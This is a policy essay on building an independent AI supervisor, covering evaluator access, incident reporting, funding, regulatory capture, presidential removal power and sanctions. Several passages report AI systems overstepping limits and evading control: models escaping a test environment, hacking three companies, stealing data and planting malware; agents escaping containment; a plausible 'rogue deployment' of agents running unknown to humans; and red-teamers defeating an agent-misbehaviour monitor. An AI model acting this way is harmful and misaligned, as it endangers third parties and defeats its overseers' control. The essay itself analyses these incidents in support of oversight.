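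Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, before Anthropic became more open in the negotiations.

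Anthropic is creating two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is using this level of access to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A reader told only that an "independent evaluator" examined Anthropic would not know which arrangement applied.

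OpenAI has given outsiders inside access for a more limited task. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. A supervisor should want more of these exercises, because an evaluator who tests only the models cannot tell whether anyone would notice a model misbehaving.

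Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave much unexamined. He is right that their presence should not reassure anyone about areas they have not reached. But a small permanent team can decide where to look and follow a problem for months, neither of which was possible on the visits to OpenAI.

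The ban on seeing architecture may prove a bigger limitation. For example, a new design could make a model's reasoning harder to read, and evaluators would need to know about it to judge whether the company's monitoring still worked. The evaluators also have access, for now, only because Anthropic agreed to it. The FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest developers to give continuing access.

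### Trade secrets and leaks

An earlier project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded evaluators, shows how much secrecy can limit what the public learns. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

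METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of Anthropic's speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

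That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public and competitors, but a poor one for keeping them from a supervisor. The company could give officials the full report and publish a shorter one that said what was left out, as METR did with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Other specialists with legal permission to see the full version could then check METR's reasoning.

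Inside access led to a public disagreement, even with heavy redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who had read only Anthropic's public report would have had much less evidence to challenge it.

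Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets or let the model's weights be stolen. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run tests on the company's own computers without being able to copy the model. An evaluator could first develop a test on a mock version of the model, then submit it for the company to run on the real one. Work that needs unrestricted access could take place in a secure room at the company, under a confidentiality contract. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

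Evaluators need good security of their own. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive to a small internal group (METR, 2026). Even so, it disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A supervisor with secrets from every frontier company would be a far more tempting target, so it should leave as much material as possible on the companies' premises.

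### Short deadlines and unreleased models

Outside testers often get a model shortly before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. A short test can catch obvious faults but leaves little time to investigate a strange result, which may require new experiments or help from the developer.

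A supervisor could start earlier by testing checkpoints during training, which would let it prepare its testing tools and learn how the model tends to fail. It would still need to repeat the most important tests on the final version, because a model can gain abilities late in training and the developer may add tools just before release.

Earlier testing is also the only way to examine models that never reach the public. The Indian Express reported that three unreleased Anthropic models, which completed training between July and October, caused the acceleration METR described. If a supervisor had waited for Anthropic to announce a release, the models could have spent months helping to build their successors without an outside check.

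METR's pilot study early in 2026 shows that companies can share their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal model, its raw reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. METR was assessing the agents' abilities, motives and opportunities, so its finding is about what could happen.

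Checking promises about internal use requires the same access. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future models, according to Business Standard. Customers cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps that promise. An embedded evaluator could check who had used the model during those 14 days and for what.

This kind of access still leaves the company some control over what an outsider sees. A supervisor could reduce that control by choosing its own samples, searching records directly and speaking to staff without their managers present. The law could also make it an offence to withhold or falsify evidence. These measures would not guarantee that inspectors found everything, but they would make hiding evidence much riskier for the company.

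### Tests that escape

More outside testing also means more places from which a model can escape. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies in 2026 after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, according to Freedman and Hadfield. In one case a model stole data, and in another it planted malware. A test meant to measure a danger had caused real harm, and nobody noticed at the time even though an outside organisation was involved.

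OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own environment, so the contractor's mistake does not show that developers are safer testers. Government testers have had incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute has published a report, cited by METR, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. The risk comes from giving a capable model hacking tasks, often with safeguards off, and relying on a barrier it may be able to break.

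Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests after discovering the break-ins, then resumed them with new controls at the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A permanent halt would have left outsiders unable to check one of the most dangerous abilities. A supervisor should instead hold evaluators and developers to the same containment rules. Before a test, someone who didn't build the test environment could confirm that it had no route to the internet. During the test, staff should watch the network and be able to cut the model off. The most dangerous tests could be run at a few secure sites, which would be easier to inspect than dozens of contractors' systems.

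### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger long before an inspector thinks to look for it. But they can lose their jobs for reporting it, and AI companies have sometimes discouraged former staff from criticising them. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees could lose valuable shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public.

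California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. The proposal by California's experts to cover contractors and former employees is therefore important, but the protection should also cover staff outside the safety teams.

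The European AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, a federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected crime or other legal violation. That law is less helpful when an employee has seen something dangerous that no law forbids, which is common in an industry with few specific rules. A law creating an AI supervisor could allow confidential reports of serious danger even when no law has been broken.

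Whistleblowers cannot replace inspectors, because they see only part of a company, may misunderstand a technical problem and sometimes have a grievance. Their reports are most useful when a supervisor can compare them with logs and accounts from other staff. If it cannot, the employee takes the risk of speaking while the company still controls the evidence.

### Compulsory incident reports

Incident reports let the supervisor learn of problems without waiting for an inspection or for an employee brave enough to complain. Their value depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model's use of deception to defeat their controls, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.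 A developer could therefore dispute whether it had to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Williams and Scurrell blame high legal thresholds like these, along with companies' commercial interests, for the undercounting of AI incidents. But if the threshold were very low and companies had to report each case separately, a supervisor would struggle to find the few that mattered. According to an Axios report cited by Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents may have acted outside acceptable bounds.

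The supervisor could require immediate reports when a model leaves its test environment, gains unauthorised access or disables monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Companies could report smaller incidents as monthly totals, with a few examples chosen by the supervisor. It would then see a sudden rise in attempts to evade monitoring before one succeeded.

The supervisor could borrow aviation's method for learning about near misses that companies overlook. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. With a similar programme for AI, an engineer who left a test environment open could admit the mistake before a model used the gap to attack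 someone.

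## Who would staff it, pay for it and appoint its heads?

People who can understand training logs and unreleased models could usually earn far more working for an AI company than inspecting one. A supervisor would therefore have to compete for staff with the companies it supervises. Its independence would depend partly on who paid for it and who could dismiss its leaders.

### What governments spend now

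In the United States, CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration has since renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its regular budget is still $10 million.

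The UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget, according to an AP report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer includes CAISI's loan and puts the ratio at almost six. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that were spread over three years, for example, the increase alone would be £40 million a year, about five times CAISI's regular budget.

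The British institute has priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers. In the United States, the Department of Energy has the most powerful government supercomputers. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, and access to those computers is one argument for choosing Energy.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure overstates its capacity to test frontier models, because the Office also promotes the use of AI in European industry and only one of its units specialises in the safety of general-purpose models. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside specialists to help it assess the most serious risks, so it too relies partly on private evaluators.

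A larger budget would not automatically let the body match what AI companies pay. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Many of Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers offered salaries over $300,000, plus shares that can be worth far more. Anthropic's employees hold an average of about $44 million each in stock, although early employees have much more than recent recruits.

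Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed more resources and had difficulty recruiting testers who could earn more elsewhere. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", which implies that many would later return to industry. Congress could let an AI supervisor pay above the ordinary federal scale, as it has done for the SEC and the banking regulators.

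### Are public or private testers good enough?

Some people in the AI industry say that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The complaint about money is hard to dispute, but the one about expertise is weaker, because Transformer says CAISI's technical staff are reputed to be among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

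CAISI's recent results look worse than its reputation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is only indirect evidence, since a company may not mention every flaw a tester finds, and CAISI did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. With a larger budget, it might close much of the gap with the British institute.

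CAISI's expertise did not give it much influence either. It appears to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted access in June, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Transformer instead describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A supervisor therefore needs a legal role in such decisions as well as good testers.

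Representative Josh Gottheimer has objected that private testers lack security clearances. Clearances matter for some tests, because a tester may need to know government secrets to judge whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work. Checks on a company's procedures rarely require secret information. Where clearances are needed, the government could grant them to selected AI evaluators, as it already does for employees of defence contractors.

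### Taxes, fees or a levy

CAISI's budget shows the weakness of relying on taxes. CAISI has no financial reason to please AI companies because they don't fund it, but it has to persuade Congress to fund it every year. Its regular funding stayed the same for three years while the models it had to test became far more capable.

The bill to make CAISI permanent would raise its budget to $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, even though members of both parties said they wanted to spend more. According to FedScoop, he did so because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead blame a House rule that limited the increase.

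A supervisor could instead charge for each review, so that the companies that create the work pay for it. The FDA charges drug companies more than $4 million for a standard application that includes clinical data. This approach suits AI less well, because a developer would pay nothing for a model it never submitted for release, and a fee for every new version could tempt developers to combine several changes into one submission.

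A yearly levy would cover supervision between releases. The OCC charges national banks according to their size and receives no money from Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor owners a fixed annual levy and bills by the hour for reviewing applications, but Congress still approves its total budget. An AI law could also combine a levy with fees, but let the supervisor spend the levy without yearly approval so that Congress could not quietly weaken it by cutting its budget.

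To illustrate what a levy might cost, suppose the supervisor employs 300 specialists, about three and a half times as many as the nuclear staffing ratio would suggest for the six companies that signed the White House Accord. Each specialist costs $400,000 a year, which covers a $250,000 salary plus benefits, support staff and secure office space. Computing costs another $180 million, and the supervised companies together earn $100 billion a year.

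- Specialists: 300 × $400,000 = $120 million
- Total with computing: $120 million + $180 million = $300 million
- Share of revenue: $300 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.3 per cent

A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $60 million, or 0.3 per cent. If computing cost twice as much, the levy would rise to 0.48 per cent. Giving every specialist a $200,000 raise would add 0.06 percentage points. The industry could easily afford the raises, but Congress might object because the specialists would then earn more than the president's $400,000 salary.

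The supervisor should probably set its budget first and then divide the cost among the companies in proportion to their revenue. If it received a fixed percentage of that revenue, its income would grow whenever the companies sold more, and it would lose money by delaying a popular model.

### How regulators become captured

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the industry it covers. A few companies with a great deal at stake follow a regulator's decisions closely, while millions of people who each have a little at stake do not. Frontier AI has the same imbalance, with a few very rich companies and a public that cannot see most of what they do.

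The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, shows how funding can make capture worse. The office got its income from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided up to 15 per cent of it. Lenders could also change regulators by changing charter type, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the office in 2007. Examiners found hundreds of problems at Washington Mutual, but the office took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending before the financial crisis. The bank failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

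A levy on AI companies would also depend heavily on a few payers. This dependence would be less dangerous if a developer could not switch to a more lenient supervisor, which is a reason to have a single federal one. But a developer might still threaten to move some of its work abroad.

A supervisor can also depend too much on a company's information. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had to ask OpenAI to search for the relevant transcripts. Officials who always worked this way could gradually adopt the company's view of which facts mattered, even if no one offered them a job or a bribe. Giving them their own computers and testers, and the right to search the company's records, would make this less likely.

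Staff movement is harder to prevent, because few people understand frontier models without having worked at a company that builds them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days over his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A conflict of interest would have been a legitimate concern, but Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A broad rule against industry ties could therefore give politicians an excuse to remove experts they dislike.

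Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a private job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies against the agency had pursued tougher cases, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. An AI evaluator might similarly impress a future employer by finding a dangerous flaw, but would have less to gain from pressing for a long delay to that employer's product.

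Christiano's roles at both CAISI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, create a more direct conflict of interest. He has promised to recuse himself from matters affected by the conflict. This is worthwhile, but in such a small industry it is hard to decide which matters those are. A harsh finding against Anthropic could help OpenAI, and a testing standard would apply to both companies. If he recused himself from everything that might affect OpenAI, CAISI would lose his advice on much of its work.

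### Cooling-off periods and public decisions

A cooling-off period prevents officials from taking certain jobs immediately after they leave. Since 2005, senior US bank examiners have generally had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. Such a rule is easier to apply in banking than in AI, because a bank examiner can join one of many other banks. A specialist who had examined all six signatories of the Accord would have to avoid most of the best-known employers in the field.

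An unpaid year out of the industry would also deter people from joining the supervisor. The supervisor could keep paying former staff during that year. In the illustration above, if 60 of the 300 specialists left each year, paying their $250,000 salaries for another year would cost $15 million, or 5 per cent of the budget. That seems reasonable, at least for those who led inspections. Junior staff could face a shorter ban that covered only companies they had personally examined.

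Published decisions would help outsiders notice favouritism. If the supervisor allowed one company to use a model internally after a sandbox failure but stopped another after a similar failure, it would have to explain the difference. It could keep attack methods and trade secrets out of the public version and give the full reasons to a congressional committee.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a presidential order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models, but the public could no longer see whether its findings were changing or whether officials acted on them. By November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing, and Congress had begun asking why.

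Fixed terms are meant to give leaders time to learn the job and make unpopular decisions. CAISI badly needs this stability. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of its parent agency now runs CAISI on an acting basis. But a seven-year term offers little protection if the president can end it at will, and the Supreme Court has made it much harder for Congress to prevent that.

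### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For most of the past century, Congress protected many regulators by putting them under commissions instead of a single official. When it created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed no more than three to belong to the same party. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not over policy disagreements.

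In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt could not remove a commissioner over such a disagreement. Courts at first applied that ruling broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress gave similar protection to officials at more than two dozen other agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026).

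In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The only reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he did not accuse them of misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had acted lawfully.

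The Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Congress can still protect the heads of an agency from being fired by the president if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), but that exception would cover few regulators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the SEC among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt.

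If Congress let a federal AI commission write safety rules, fine developers or block models, the commission would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its members without giving a reason. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a commission that only studied AI and published advice, but that commission could not make a company do anything.

Requiring members from both parties would not help much. TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that a president can now remove commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty. Trump did this at the Federal Trade Commission, where all the remaining members are Republicans.

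The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided 5–4 the same day, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenges her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. The justices said the Federal Reserve has a unique historical tradition, which a new AI commission would lack.

The ruling may also affect ordinary staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority had not explicitly exempted the rules that protect many federal workers from political dismissal. Other Supreme Court precedents still support those rules, so an evaluator is not yet in the same position as a commissioner. But an evaluator who fears dismissal may soften a report even if it would later prove illegal to fire them.

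Chief Justice John Roberts argued that presidential control makes officials accountable to voters, who know whom to blame for officials' decisions if the president can dismiss them. Sotomayor called the ruling "grievously wrong" and said it put the president above Congress and the courts. Both concerns matter for AI. Voters should be able to change a policy that could affect the whole country, but a president could use that control to protect a favoured company or punish a critical one.

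CAISI never had a commission's protections, so it shows what political control can look like. Two former government officials told AP that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen if officials gave CAISI a larger budget but kept its least convenient findings private.

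Congress can still make interference harder to hide by requiring the supervisor to publish test results by a certain date and letting affected people sue if it does not. A president could replace the commissioners but could not cancel that duty without a new law. States also have more freedom, because the ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials. New York's new AI office and California's licensing agency answer to their governors, which is another reason for Congress to be careful about overriding state supervision.

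### Would a private body be more independent?

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that the Supreme Court has ruled out an independent federal AI regulator. Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet department, the Republican Senate leader John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a version of FINRA that reports to a Treasury official. Gadinis objects that each would ultimately depend on someone the president can dismiss.

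Gadinis would instead build on the companies' own safety procedures. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He does not think these procedures are enough, because nobody independent checks that the companies follow them. He wants private experts to write a common safety standard and outside auditors to check compliance.

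His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards. It was essentially a club for about 25 years, until the SEC said it would not accept the committee's standards without reform. In 2001 the founders replaced it with a board whose members worked full time, gave up their links to accounting firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, but it cannot write the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them.

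This is a better design than a board run by the companies. An AI version could recruit specialists at market salaries, and the president could not dismiss them. Its standards might also be easier to use in several countries than ones written in Washington. But private standard-setting in accounting has depended on governments. The London committee reformed itself because the SEC could refuse to recognise its work, and companies follow accounting standards because public authorities require it.

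Being private has not protected accounting rule-makers from political pressure either. In March 2009, members of Congress told the head of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, to relax its treatment of assets whose market prices had collapsed, and threatened to legislate if it refused. The board changed its guidance within three weeks. A private AI board could face similar pressure if a strict test put a valuable release at risk.

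Gadinis also overstates his case when he says the EU's AI Act copied the companies' system almost intact. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks of the current kind. The company procedures had more influence on the later rules for the most capable models.

The strongest reply to Gadinis is that voters cannot vote out the trustees of a private foundation. A technical board is well suited to deciding how many times to test a model or how to protect its weights, but how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept is a political judgement. If a president's AI regulator makes that judgement badly, voters can at least remove the president.

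A public official could set and enforce the acceptable level of risk, while a protected private board designed the tests. The president would still control enforcement, but would have to pressure a separate body to change an inconvenient test, and outsiders would notice the change more easily.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, is by contrast directly under the White House. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. The group will coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

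The White House has not published details of the Force's powers, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Public information about the Force comes largely from press reports about its charter. According to these reports, Clayton has three deputies: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon technology official Emil Michael and the federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

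The Force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI risks. The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group will consider whether the law should make AI companies report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It is also examining how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

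No act of Congress created the Force, and the president can dissolve it or replace its members. It can coordinate agencies with existing powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, but it has no new power to license a developer or block a model. When it told companies in October that disclosing certain incidents was "not optional", it relied on political pressure or on another agency's authority. Representative Lori Trahan says the Force cannot replace a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer has questioned whether it will produce real protections.

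The task force's membership raises some of the same conflicts of interest as recruitment to CAISI. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that manages more than $45 billion, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm has invested heavily in AI. His experience there may help him recruit technical staff, but a task force that advises on regulation should have public rules about when members must stand aside.

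The larger conflict is in the Force's mandate, because Trump wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as protect the public. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power while supervising its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened supervision.

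## What could it do when a company breaks the rules?

A supervisor with good staff and secure funding would still need a way to make a company obey. The table lists nine possible sanctions in order of severity. Details vary between laws, so each entry describes the usual case unless it names a particular law or bill.

| Sanction | What the supervisor must show | How fast it acts | How a company can contest it |
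|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Evidence that will stand up to public criticism | Days or weeks | Reply in public; ask to keep trade secrets out |
| Order to correct | A broken rule or, in the EU, a well-founded concern about a serious risk | Weeks or months | Offer a different remedy; go to court |
| Fine | In the EU, an intentional or negligent breach | Months or years | Answer the preliminary findings; go to court |
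| Limits on use | A specific risk that the limits would reduce | Hours to weeks | Ask for reconsideration; go to court |
| Blocked release | Where release needs approval, only that the company's evidence is inadequate; elsewhere, a danger | At once where release needs approval; elsewhere, days or weeks | Submit more evidence; go to court |
| Halted training | Under the FRONTIER Act, an imminent catastrophic risk | Days | Request a hearing; go to court |
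| Emergency shutdown | Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that a listed incident has happened | As soon as the company can carry it out | Petition within 48 hours while the order stays in force; go to court within 60 days |
| Loss of licence | Serious or repeated breaches | Months, or at once with an emergency suspension | Hearing, then court |
| Personal liability | For prison, usually a deliberate offence, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Years | Criminal trial and appeal |

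The milder sanctions are faster partly because they take less away from the company. An order to correct a problem can be even faster if the company cooperates. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can discuss a problem with a company before ordering anything, and can make the company's promises legally binding. Showing that the company broke a specific promise is then much easier than showing that its model was too dangerous.

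Limits on use can reduce a danger without cutting off every customer. If a model starts helping people to hack, the supervisor could order the developer to disable the model's hacking tools or suspend certain accounts. A hospital could still use the same model to summarise medical notes.

A company ordered to halt training would keep most of its work. Developers regularly save checkpoints, so the company could later continue from the last one, though it would lose time and pay for idle chips. A company can pause under an order just as it can voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in under three months in 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

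Losing a licence would hurt an AI company only if the law required one, just as expulsion from FINRA hurts brokers because the law requires them to belong. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a licence, and its penalties are the harshest of any major proposal. A company could lose its federal charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction, and executives who violated the ban on superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison, Scripps News reported. Sanders said he had modelled these penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the sponsors' summary defines superintelligence so broadly that it would be hard for prosecutors to prove fairly that an executive had broken the ban.

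A narrower kind of personal liability already exists in finance. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI law could require a named executive to certify that the company had run its promised safety tests and reported every incident. This would punish lying about safety, which is easier to prove than recklessness, and would give the executive a strong reason to check.

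### How large are the fines?

The fines in force or about to take effect differ enormously in size. The last column shows how long a company earning $65 billion a year would take to earn the amount of each fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
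| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 8 minutes, then 24 |

The maximum European fine is 3 per cent of a company's annual revenue, or just under 11 days' revenue, whatever the company's size. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, that would be $1.95 billion. The same company takes in about $124,000 a minute, so it earns $1 million in just over eight minutes.

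The €15 million figure matters more for small companies, because it exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any developer whose annual turnover is below €500 million. A start-up with €30 million in turnover could in theory face a fine equal to six months' revenue, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to reduce a risk. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Procedural rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 cover the developer's right to see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The developer can then challenge a fine in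 the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply than newer ones and don't face full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue could avoid a month's delay by skipping required safety tests, and the delay would cost it 5 per cent of that month's revenue, or about $270 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay, but a $1.95 billion fine would if it thought the chance of paying was more than about one in seven.

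Small fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to meet. Publishing a safety plan or filing an incident report costs a large developer far less than $1 million, so the developer has little reason to risk the fine. The American state laws consist largely of such duties, but their fines are too small to enforce an expensive one, such as delaying a release.

A company can treat even a huge fine as a cost of business. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The fine was about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum percentage under the AI Act. Facebook's shares rose when the amount leaked, because investors had expected a large fine and could now stop worrying about it. The settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that Facebook was complying with the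 order, which he could not treat as an expense.

Fines that grow each day are better at making a company stop a continuing violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The company in the example takes in about $178 million a day, so it would lose at most 11 per cent of its revenue and could keep a very profitable model running. At that rate, the fines would take 98 days to reach the European maximum. The bill would also let the government ask a federal court to intervene, which is a more serious threat because executives who defy a court can go to jail.

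### Deciding under uncertainty

Blocking a release is harder to justify than fining a company that has already done something wrong, because the supervisor has to act before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm. It could block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

Suppose that blocking a safe model for a month would cost its developer and customers $300 million, while releasing a dangerous one would cause $1 billion in damage, one of California's thresholds for a catastrophe. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it costs less on average when:

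p × $1 billion > (1 − p) × $300 million

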